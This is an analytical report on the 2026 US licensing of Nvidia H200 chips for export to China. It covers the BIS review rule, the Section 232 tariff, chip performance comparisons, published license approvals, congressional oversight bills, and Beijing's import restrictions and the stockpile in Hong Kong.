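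Labs could only partly work around the shortage. Graylin and colleagues report that the most advanced Chinese models still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which labs accessed through partners abroad. Several people told Graylin that the shortage left less compute for safety testing. He doesn't name his sources, and many of the Chinese participants wanted Washington to relax its restrictions, which gave them a reason to exaggerate the damage, but also to say that labs were coping and the controls were pointless.

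## The American decision to license the H200

President Trump's offer of the H200 was a month old when the AGI-Next speakers met on 10 January 2026, but BIS did not publish the rule that put the offer into effect until 13 January.

Trump had made the offer in a social media post on 8 December 2025, saying Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China on conditions that protected national security. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) quotes his promise that 25% would go to the United States. The law firm briefing on JD Supra says the offer also covered the MI325X, a comparable chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD. The offer did not include Blackwell or Rubin. A month later, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026), the security conditions were still unclear, and neither the White House nor the Commerce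 Department answered questions about them.

### The conditions in the January rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. Nvidia still needed a license for every sale. BIS changed only how it would review applications, moving from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips and buyers that met its conditions.

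The first condition is a limit on performance. A chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H200's bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes a second, so the chip is well below both limits. BIS seems to have set them with the MI325X in mind. By AMD's published figures, that chip has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second.

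Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped from a third country and for resale inside China, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). It also kept the presumption for Chinese companies' operations in other countries. Oddly, this gave Alibaba a better chance of a license for H200s in Shanghai than in Malaysia, even though American officials would probably find the chips easier to inspect in Malaysia.

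An independent laboratory has to test the chips in the United States before they are exported. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It checks the chips' TPP, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and link speed against the license application. It has to review every shipment but can test only a sample of the chips. BIS said in its press release that the tests cover "performance and security", but the regulation requires the laboratory to confirm only the technical specifications. The tests can catch a chip that is more powerful than Nvidia declared, but they can't show who will use it.

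BIS also limited exports of each chip model to China to half of what the company had shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from when the model first went on sale to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers by then, it could send up to 500,000 to China. BIS states the limit in units in its introduction and in total TPP in the regulation, but the two are equivalent for a single model. American customers were already moving to Blackwell, so the H200 limit would soon almost stop rising.

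The limit also appears to close off Nvidia's earlier strategy of designing chips for China. A chip made only for Chinese buyers has no American sales, so a limit of half its American sales would be zero. Nvidia could still apply for a license to sell another chip like the H20, but on this wording the chip wouldn't qualify for case-by-case review.

A related condition requires Nvidia to certify that sales to China won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. This is hard to prove because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips on closely related processes, so capacity used for an H200 could often have gone to a Blackwell chip instead.

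The longest conditions concern the buyer. The chips must not be for military use or for a company on the Entity List, and neither military users nor listed companies may use them remotely. Nvidia must describe how the buyer screens its own customers and guards the building. Nvidia must also name any remote users that are in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or that have parent companies there.

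A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's approval to share the parameters of any model trained on the chips with anyone not named in the license. Read literally, this could stop Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, from publishing an open Qwen model trained on licensed H200s. BIS may not have intended that, but the wording makes no exception for open models.

Nvidia has to certify most of this on its customers' behalf. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but it would have to do so with fewer people. In *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff*, Tom's Hardware blamed the agency's delays for Nvidia having sold no H200s to China months after the White House agreed to the sales.

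### How the government would collect its 25%

The 25% charge is a tariff and isn't mentioned in the BIS rule. Trump imposed it on chips of this class as BIS was issuing the rule, using Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets presidents restrict imports on national security grounds. A direct fee on the licenses would have run into the same legal problems as the 15% that officials had wanted from H20 sales, including the constitutional ban on export taxes. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the rule and the tariff as parallel measures.

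The export rule's testing requirement makes the tariff apply to H200s bound for China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia would have no need to send them through the United States if the rule didn't require testing there. The importer pays the duty when the chips arrive, which would be $5,000 on a chip declared at $20,000. The tariff exempts chips for American data centers, so it falls mainly on chips passing through the country.

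The duty is formally a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows. But a court might ask whether a duty on goods that enter the country only for re-export is really a tax on exports.

### How much better the H200 is

Most of the figures in this table come from the manufacturers' published specifications:

| Chip | Generation | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Within the January limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
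| H20 | Hopper, for China | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | yes |
| H200 | Hopper | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | yes |
| AMD MI325X | | about 20,900 | 256 GB | 6 TB/s | yes |
| B200 | Blackwell | about 36,000 | up to 192 GB | 8 TB/s | no |
| Rubin | Rubin | about 140,000 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | no |

The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP but only 20% more memory bandwidth. The improvement is therefore much greater for training, which depends mainly on arithmetic, than for inference, where the H20 was already good. Ten thousand H20s running at full speed would take nearly 13 months to perform 10^26 operations, while ten thousand H200s would take about 58 days. If the H200s sat idle 60% of the time, which is not unusual in a large training run, the job would take nearly five months.

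Even so, some people in the industry thought the H200 was too weak for training the largest models. The B200 has 2.3 times its TPP, and the practical difference can be larger. TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with, so running faster on shorter numbers doesn't raise the score. But a lab that can train in a 4-bit format gets about 9,000 trillion operations a second from a B200. The H200 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so the lab would have to use 8-bit operations, which the H200 runs at 1,979 trillion a second, less than a quarter as many.

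The links between chips matter too. Training takes far more memory than running a finished model, because the chips must also store the corrections to each parameter and a record of earlier ones. A common setup uses about 16 bytes for each parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters fills 16,000 gigabytes, or 114 H200s. Nvidia usually connects Hopper chips by its fastest links in groups of eight, so the model would need 15 servers, connected by a slower network. The same model would fill 84 B200s, and Nvidia sells Blackwell in racks that connect 72 chips by fast links. The H200s would spend more of their time waiting for data from each other, especially with a mixture-of-experts model, which constantly sends data between experts.

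Labs can still train models on H200s. DeepSeek built a leading model on the H800, which has less memory and slower links. A lab can compensate for weaker chips by buying more of them, though this takes more electricity, space and engineering work. "Too weak" is best understood as a judgment about cost and speed when competing against labs with Blackwell. Chinese labs couldn't legally import Blackwell, and compared with the H20 or most of what they could buy at home, the H200 was a very good chip.

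### What BIS approved

BIS normally keeps license applications confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish some of them. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), called it the most detailed disclosure in that law's history. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS had approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals came from 21 applications and appear in a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

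EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers, who account for 572,000 of the chips:

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
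| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |

BIS probably capped each buyer at 75,000 chips from each supplier, since that number comes up so often. ByteDance and Tencent each reached 150,000 by buying from both Nvidia and AMD, with a subsidiary buying the AMD chips.

75,000 H200s is a lot of compute for a single lab. Running at 40% of full speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 20 days. Training Meituan's LongCat 2.0 took about a tenth as many operations, which these chips could perform in about two days. Lin's team at Alibaba would have had to share the chips with paying customers, but even a fifth of them would have been 15,000.

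If all 879,868 chips were H200s, they would provide roughly as much computing power as all the Chinese-made AI chips in Zakaria's estimate. The 3.4 million chips requested would provide more than all the computing power he estimated Chinese companies could use, including what they rented abroad.

The requests probably overstate the shortage that the AGI-Next speakers described. Companies don't have to pay for chips when they apply for a license, and a company that expects officials to cut its request has a reason to ask for more. China's biggest internet companies spent about $57 billion on all capital investment in 2025, or less than $17,000 for each chip requested. The 50% limit would probably also have stopped many of the sales. To send 3.4 million chips to China, Nvidia and AMD would have needed to sell 6.8 million of the same models in the United States, equal to about a third of the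 world's AI computing power. Still, the approvals alone show that large Chinese companies had found American suppliers willing to seek licenses for hundreds of thousands of chips.

BIS marked the approved sales "Approved, not shipped", and by the time Mast published the records, Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) had reported in May that about ten Chinese companies had licenses but none had received any chips.

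Mast's release drew attention to the buyers. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, as Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) notes. BIS didn't necessarily break its own rule, which excludes military users and companies on the Entity List, because the Pentagon's list is separate and serves other purposes. According to Inquisitr, the Pentagon also listed some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licenses. More seriously, the committee alleged that Nvidia had asked in the applications to rely on possible fronts for chip smuggling to help deliver its chips.

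Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed its staff in the preceding months to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited that week in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, reports that two of them said he had told staff to approve some exports over the objections of other departments. Robbins, Schmitz and Larson (2026), in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips*, describe similar concerns among cabinet officials and intelligence agencies about the Chinese companies that Commerce had cleared to handle Nvidia's chips.

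Overruling the other departments is more significant than the pressure to work faster, which is not suspicious in itself because BIS was short of staff and applicants were complaining of delays. Under the January rule, BIS and the agencies that review applications with it are supposed to judge each application on its merits, and their objections are one of the few checks on an administration that wants the sales to go through. But BIS had approved only about a quarter of the requested chips by May, so approval was far from automatic, at least until then.

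### Arguments for and against selling

Trump justified the sales mainly in economic terms. He said they would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. At an illustrative price of $25,000 each, the 879,868 chips approved by May would bring in $22 billion, of which the tariff could yield up to $5.5 billion. By comparison, Nvidia's data center business was already taking in $51 billion a quarter with almost no sales to China. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former officials object in principle, concerned that Washington was trading national security decisions for revenue after years of refusing Beijing's attempts to negotiate on such terms.

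Kessler made a more strategic argument in a January press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, saying that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Most AI developers write code for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and moving to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting much of that code. If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips, they have less reason to do that work for Huawei's. The argument relies on a real weakness, since Yao had named software as one of China's main bottlenecks at AGI-Next.

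The usual reply is that Beijing wants Chinese companies to stop depending on American technology whatever Washington does. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese policy already aimed at self-reliance, and that Beijing tends to restrict foreign companies' access to its market as Chinese companies become more capable. Chinese companies had also learned from the H20 ban of April 2025 that American supply could end suddenly. Many Chinese developers would keep using CUDA even without the H200, because their companies rent Nvidia chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. H200 sales might slow the move to Huawei's software, but they probably wouldn't prevent it.

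Supporters also hope the H200 will take sales from Huawei, leaving it less money to spend on better chips. But if Huawei can sell every chip SMIC can make for it, H200s would add to China's supply without replacing many Ascend chips, and Huawei would lose little. This was probably the case in early 2026, because Chinese labs were short of compute and the Council on Foreign Relations thought China's factories would need years to match three million H200s. The argument would be stronger if Chinese production grew enough that Huawei had to compete for customers.

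Opponents worry most about military use. At a House hearing in January, lawmakers and expert witnesses played down the idea that China was about to overtake the United States in AI. But all warned that more American chips could greatly help Beijing's military ambitions as well as its AI industry, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The administration can answer that the rule forbids military use and makes buyers screen their customers, but those safeguards rely heavily on Nvidia's certifications about Chinese companies, which Beijing can order to cooperate.

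A better answer, though it only partly helps the administration, is that most military uses of AI don't require 75,000 chips, and China's army could probably get a few thousand from smugglers or Chinese manufacturers. Refusing licenses to Alibaba and Tencent would therefore do little to keep AI chips away from the army. It would do more to limit the quality of the models that Chinese companies train, which the army could later use. How much that matters depends on whether a better general model brings a real military advantage.

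The other main objection is that sales would shrink the American lead in compute, which was about five to one counting smuggled and rented chips. Delivering all the chips BIS had approved by May would have reduced the lead to 3.8 to one, and delivering all 3.4 million requested, to about 2.3 to one. These figures leave out the new chips that American companies were quickly adding.

According to Axios, the administration replied that the chips on offer were generations behind the latest technology. The H200 was one generation behind Blackwell and two behind Rubin. But its age matters less than what buyers could get instead, and the best alternative Nvidia could sell in China was the much weaker H20.

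The economic benefit to the United States is modest, and the strategic benefit is doubtful as long as Huawei can sell everything it makes. The chips would have considerably reduced the American lead if they had arrived in the numbers BIS approved, because they would have gone to companies that were short of this kind of compute.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Members of both parties in Congress wanted a say in these decisions. Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025), the bill would require the government to notify Congress of AI chip sales to adversaries, as it already does for large arms sales. The bill would cover any chip at least as capable as the H20 and give lawmakers 30 days to respond.

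The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present, Roll Call reported. The committee's version also banned sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia’s China win* (2026). The administration wasn't licensing Blackwell chips for China, so the ban would mainly prevent it from doing so later.

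Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his version into the Senate's defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The full House had passed its own defense bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The two chambers then had to agree on a common text.

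Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first publicly signaled support for the chip measures on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this "a significant endorsement". According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement the supporters needed. The version he accepted would ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It also covers Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers. Two related bills, one on tracking exported chips and one on chipmaking machines, would go into the defense bill with it.

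In 2025, Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to keep an earlier chip bill, the Gain AI Act, out of the defense package. At a Senate hearing on the day of Scott's endorsement, Banks accused Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang of spending $5 million lobbying against his bill and now claiming to support it.

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not yet voted on the final defense bill, and Trump would still have to sign it. The act as described would let BIS keep licensing the H200 case by case and give Congress 30 days to object. How much this would restrain a president depends on the procedure for objecting. Under the arms-sale procedure, both chambers have to pass a resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto, so in practice stopping a sale takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

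## Beijing's import limits and what became of the H200s

A BIS license allowed Nvidia to send H200s to a Chinese company, but the company also needed its own government's permission to import them. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026) explains that a company could have one permission without the other. In 2026 the Chinese permission was much harder to get. BIS had approved sales of hundreds of thousands of chips by May, but by November several large Chinese companies had received only about 10,000 each.

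### How Beijing controls imports

BIS publishes its rules, but Chinese officials have mostly told companies in private what they may buy. Outsiders know those terms from unnamed people who talked to reporters.

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, seems to be the most important body. The commission decides on each H200 purchase individually, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which cites the Financial Times. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the technology sector, probably has a say too. Neither body replied when Reuters asked about a backlog of H200s for a story that AsiaOne ran as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). In 2025 a different body, the internet regulator, acted against Nvidia's H20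 and RTX Pro 6000D.

Officials can ask companies not to order a chip. The request may have no legal force, but few large Chinese companies would ignore it. The planning commission can also refuse a purchase, or allow it with a limit on the number of chips and conditions on their use. Customs officers can stop chips that arrive without permission.

Hong Kong has its own customs system, so a chip can arrive there without entering the mainland. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, and Nvidia needs a BIS license to send H200s there. An H200 that Nvidia has legally shipped to a Hong Kong warehouse has therefore cleared American export controls but not Chinese import controls.

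Private guidance lets officials change their policy quickly and treat some companies differently from others. It also makes their intentions hard for a supplier to understand, as Nvidia found in January.

### Approvals without deliveries

On 8 January 2026, two days before AGI-Next, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that Chinese officials had asked some technology companies to halt their H200 orders and might next require purchases of Chinese AI chips. That same week, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told reporters in Las Vegas that Chinese demand for the H200 was "very high", that purchase orders implied Beijing's approval, and that Nvidia had already restarted its supply chain. But the orders showed only that Chinese companies wanted the chips, and Nvidia was building them before it knew whether officials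 would allow the imports.

Later in January, The Information reported that China had approved a first batch of H200 imports. The approvals were conditional, and The Information also reported that China was restricting purchases of Nvidia chips to special circumstances. No deliveries followed for months. On 24 February, David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

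Washington probably caused some of this delay. BIS had published its rule only in mid-January and was short of licensing staff, and a company with a Chinese permit still had to wait for the American license. By mid-May, the main obstacle was in Beijing. BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips by 11 May, but Semafor reported two days later that Nvidia had still sold no H200s to China.

Semafor was covering President Trump's trip to Beijing to meet Xi Jinping, which Huang joined at the last minute. His presence raised hopes of a deal on chips, and a former Taiwanese legislator suggested that Trump wanted him there as leverage. Any understanding the two presidents reached about the H200 made little difference over the next two months.

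Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that his assessment covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. The shipments were the first since Trump's decision. The number of Chinese companies with American licenses was still growing, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

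### Training only, on public data

A week before Kessler testified, The Information had reported that Beijing was planning a limited opening. China's largest AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, would be able to buy some H200s. Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026), by a research firm that follows Chinese policy, summarizes the terms:

- The total could come to fewer than 200,000 chips.
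- Companies could use them only for training and would have to run inference on Chinese processors.
- They could process only public data on them, not sensitive data such as information about Chinese customers.

The total was less than half of what the companies had requested early in the year, so if it was close to 200,000, they had asked for something over 400,000. American suppliers had meanwhile applied to BIS to sell China 3.4 million chips. These applications covered AMD as well as Nvidia, and probably more buyers, but the difference is still large. A company had little to lose by appearing in a large American application, but asking Beijing for too many foreign chips could make it look unpatriotic. True demand was probably between the two figures.

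The Chinese and American lists of buyers may not have matched either. Beijing planned to let DeepSeek buy H200s, but DeepSeek wasn't among the main buyers in the American license records from May. Unless DeepSeek had a smaller license or got one later, China may have let it import chips that Nvidia wasn't allowed to send.

The restriction to training kept Nvidia out of inference, where Chinese chips could compete best. Trivium China sees the plan as an attempt to give labs "just enough". On this reading, Chinese chipmakers would keep the inference market, and the cap on the number of chips would stop Nvidia from crowding out their efforts to make training chips. This is convincing because a government worried only about security would have little reason to treat training and inference differently.

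The condition could help research teams like Lin Junyang's at Alibaba, which was losing compute to paying customers, because they wouldn't have to share the H200s with those customers. But Alibaba could move its existing training work to the H200s and use the freed chips to serve customers, so the team might gain much less compute than the size of the purchase suggests.

Training and inference are also hard to separate. Reinforcement learning is now a large part of how labs train models to reason and act as agents. The model generates many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the lab adjusts the model to favor the better ones. Generating those answers is the same computation as answering a user, and it often takes most of the computing time. It is unclear whether Beijing would count this step as training, or how officials would check how a company used its chips.

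The data condition would barely affect pretraining, because most of the text comes from the public internet. It would matter more when companies refined a pretrained model on user conversations or trained video recommendation systems. Trivium China attributes the condition to lingering cybersecurity fears, which the internet regulator had also raised about the H20.

Trivium China added that it wouldn't consider the plan a done deal until money and chips changed hands.

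### The first deliveries and the stock in Hong Kong

That began in August. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in the preceding weeks, and a few other companies could soon get similar shipments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Of the companies whose researchers spoke at AGI-Next, press reports have named only Tencent as a recipient.

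Ten thousand Nvidia chips was about 13% of the 75,000 BIS had approved for each company. Running at 40% of full speed, they could train a model like Meituan's LongCat 2.0 in about two weeks. That many chips would be a useful addition for a research team, but far from enough to match an American lab.

Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of their licensed chips off the mainland, and regulators were directing them to Hong Kong, according to Tom's Hardware. The appeal may have been that Chinese companies could use Nvidia's chips over a network without filling mainland data centers with them. But Tom's Hardware says that Hong Kong can't power the chips. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

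By early November, about 600,000 H200s had piled up in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to two people cited by AsiaOne. One person said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the preceding months, and three said small quantities had also entered through intermediaries and indirect routes. Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports.

If the figure is right, the 600,000 chips in the warehouses would have added about a fifth to the computing power that Zakaria estimated Chinese companies could use. American controls were no longer what kept these chips from Chinese labs.

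Prices on the mainland suggest that many buyers wanted H200s. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times as much as a year earlier. That is over $110,000 for each chip and its share of the server. EconoTimes found a lower price in a tender at Northwestern Polytechnical University, where the chosen supplier offered two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $66,000) each. The university is on the Entity List, so Nvidia couldn't have expected a license to supply it. *$5.4 Billion In Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) Chips Sit Idle In Hong Kong* (Prior, 2026) gives the H200's price as $27,000. Both per-chip figures are more than double that, though neither proves that a sale took place.

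Beijing's limits explain only part of the difference. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that the company's chips were becoming more expensive to use everywhere, and that some customers were paying up to twice the original price to renew long-term rentals of Hopper chips. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported her remarks in *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), its account of the company's earnings call.

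The largest companies seemed to have money to spend. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the American rules. At list price the order would cost over $35 billion, more than twice the cost of 600,000 H200s at $27,000 each. An order doesn't guarantee payment, and Beijing could block this card as it had blocked others. Even so, the order supports the view that big Chinese companies were limited more by access to chips than by money.

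Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in Washington, whom Prior quotes, takes Beijing's willingness to leave so many useful chips in warehouses as a sign that China doesn't consider short-term advantages decisive and is confident of replacing American chips in the medium term. He may be right, but Beijing could also fear that Washington would cut off the H200 as it did the H20 in April 2025. It might then refuse the chip even if it doubted that Huawei could soon match it. Refusing also hurt Chinese labs less than it seemed to, because they could rent better Nvidia chips abroad.

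### What $2.4 billion buys

On 17 November, Nvidia gave the first hard figure for its sales. Kress said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data center products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A year earlier, quarterly sales of the H20 were about $50 million. The $2.4 billion was 2.2% of the $107.6 billion total that Nvidia reported for its data center business.

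To turn this into a number of chips requires a price, and Prior's $27,000 is not well supported. He multiplies it by an estimated Chinese demand of 2 million chips and gets $5.4 billion, when the answer is $54 billion. His total would be right for 200,000 chips, which happens to be the upper limit in Beijing's July plan. The price itself is plausible, and at that price Nvidia sold:

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

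Since the price is uncertain, the table shows the result at several other prices. The third row adds the 25% tariff to Prior's figure, in case Nvidia passed it on to buyers.

| Revenue per chip | H200s sold for $2.4 billion | Companies supplied at 10,000 each | Value of 600,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 120,000 | 12 | $12.0 billion |
| $27,000 | 89,000 | 9 | $16.2 billion |
| $33,750 | 71,000 | 7 | $20.3 billion |
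| $48,000 | 50,000 | 5 | $28.8 billion |

The sales match the reported deliveries fairly well. "Several" companies probably means fewer than nine, but some may have received more than 10,000 chips, and Nvidia may have sold some to buyers who kept them in Hong Kong. The $2.4 billion may also include H20s, which are also Hopper chips, or complete boards, which cost more per chip. Every chip count in the table is below the 200,000 in the July plan.

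A stock of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong doesn't fit Nvidia's sales figures. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth nearly seven times the $2.4 billion Nvidia sold to China in the quarter. They would have had to sell for at most $4,000 each to stay within that total. Nvidia can't have sold many of them before the quarter either, because Kessler was still calling the exports trivial less than two weeks before it began.

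Nvidia most likely hadn't sold the chips. A company normally records revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, so chips that Nvidia had moved to Hong Kong but still owned would count as inventory. The Financial Times had reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers. If these were mostly the same chips, the revenue figure is consistent with the size of the stock.

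But other difficulties remain. Kessler's statement covered Hong Kong, so nearly all 600,000 chips would have had to arrive there in the 16 weeks between his testimony and the Reuters report. Each would have passed through the United States for testing and incurred the 25% tariff. At a declared value of $27,000 per chip, Nvidia or its partners would have owed about $4 billion in duty on chips that Beijing might never let in.

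At least 300,000 of the chips that BIS had approved by May were AMD's, which leaves at most 580,000 for Nvidia. Nvidia would have needed further approvals after May to send 600,000 H200s to Hong Kong in addition to those that reached the mainland. It may have received those approvals, since BIS was still licensing new buyers in July.

Smuggling could explain some of the stock, but probably not most of it. Zakaria estimated that all the AI chips smuggled into China had the computing power of 450,000 H100s, less than that of the stock in Hong Kong alone. The estimate of 600,000 may also be too high, or may include chips that Nvidia had set aside for China but stored elsewhere. That estimate comes from two unnamed people, while the $2.4 billion is Nvidia's own figure and several reports agree on deliveries of about 10,000 per company.

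### Nvidia stops shipping

On the same call, Kress said Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data center products to China and had left them out of its forecast. The statement about shipping was more significant than the forecast, because in August Nvidia had also assumed no revenue from data center chips in China for the coming quarter, and then sold $2.4 billion worth. Kress didn't say why Nvidia had stopped shipping or whether it would start again, and the company had announced no resumption by early December.

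Betz (2026) notes in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Washington was still allowing the sales. But Nvidia had reasons to be careful. According to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026), Huang had resigned five days before the call, leaving Kress as interim chief executive, and Nvidia's sales to China were under closer scrutiny. On the day of the call, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security and export controls. Prior adds that the administration was preparing new restrictions to close loopholes in the controls.

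The halt can be explained without any of this. If there were hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong that Beijing wouldn't let in, Nvidia had no reason to send more. Nvidia also had little to lose by stopping. It was forecasting revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 3%, and that 3% is $3.9 billion, more than it had just earned from licensed sales to China.

More H200s may still reach Chinese companies despite the halt. The chips in Hong Kong have already left the United States, and if Beijing changed its mind, their owners could move them to the mainland without Nvidia shipping any more.

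## Were the speakers lobbying Beijing to allow H200 purchases?

By November 2026, Beijing's limits were a bigger obstacle than Washington's to Chinese labs getting H200s. Chinese officials were still working out those limits when the AGI-Next speakers met in January, so a speaker who complained about a lack of compute might have been trying to influence them. The day after the meeting, Semafor cited a single analyst of Chinese technology who thought the speakers wanted to persuade Beijing to permit H200 purchases.

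Semafor didn't name the analyst or give any reasons for the idea, and the analyst doesn't seem to have explained it publicly anywhere else. But it can be compared with what the speakers' employers wanted and what the speakers said.

### The Chinese debate over buying the H200

Within days of Trump's offer in December 2025, Chinese officials held emergency meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and asked them to assess their demand for the H200, according to The Information. The Standard's *ByteDance Alibaba keen to order Nvidia H200 chips after Trump green light* cites people familiar with Nvidia's supply chain, who said the companies were keen to buy because no Chinese chip could match the H200 for training. Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?* collects other Chinese views from that week. A representative of a cloud company said Chinese chips had only caught up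 with the H20. An analyst at a chip design firm said the H200 would work almost immediately because developers had written a lot of code for Hopper chips.

Xiang Ligang, a prominent telecoms commentator, opposed large purchases. He said Washington could ban the chip again at any time and might be able to monitor or control it. He also said that China had suffered no chip shortage after it stopped buying H20s, and that some computing centers had spare capacity. If officials believed him, they had little reason to let the H200 in. A month later, Lin Junyang of Alibaba complained that his team had too little compute for research, which countered Xiang's argument whether or not Lin meant it to. Both men could have been right, because computing centers can have spare capacity on chips that are hard to train on while labs are short of better ones.

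Chinese chipmakers had the most to lose. Caixin's *Beijing’s H200 Chip Dilemma* (2025) warned that the H200 could take sales from Cambricon and Moore Threads just as they were getting established. A consultant cited by Geopolitechs thought the immediate danger was small. Cambricon had shipped 70,000 to 80,000 chips in 2025 and expected to ship about 150,000 in 2026, less than 4% of the at least 4 million that Chinese cloud companies needed. The consultant worried more that H200s would make Chinese companies more dependent on Nvidia's software in the long run. TIME cites an estimate that the American rule might give China access to 890,000 H200s, more than twice as many chips as Chinese manufacturers were likely to make in 2026.

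But the chip industry was divided. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said in an interview that imports could relieve some of the pressure on AI research, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*.

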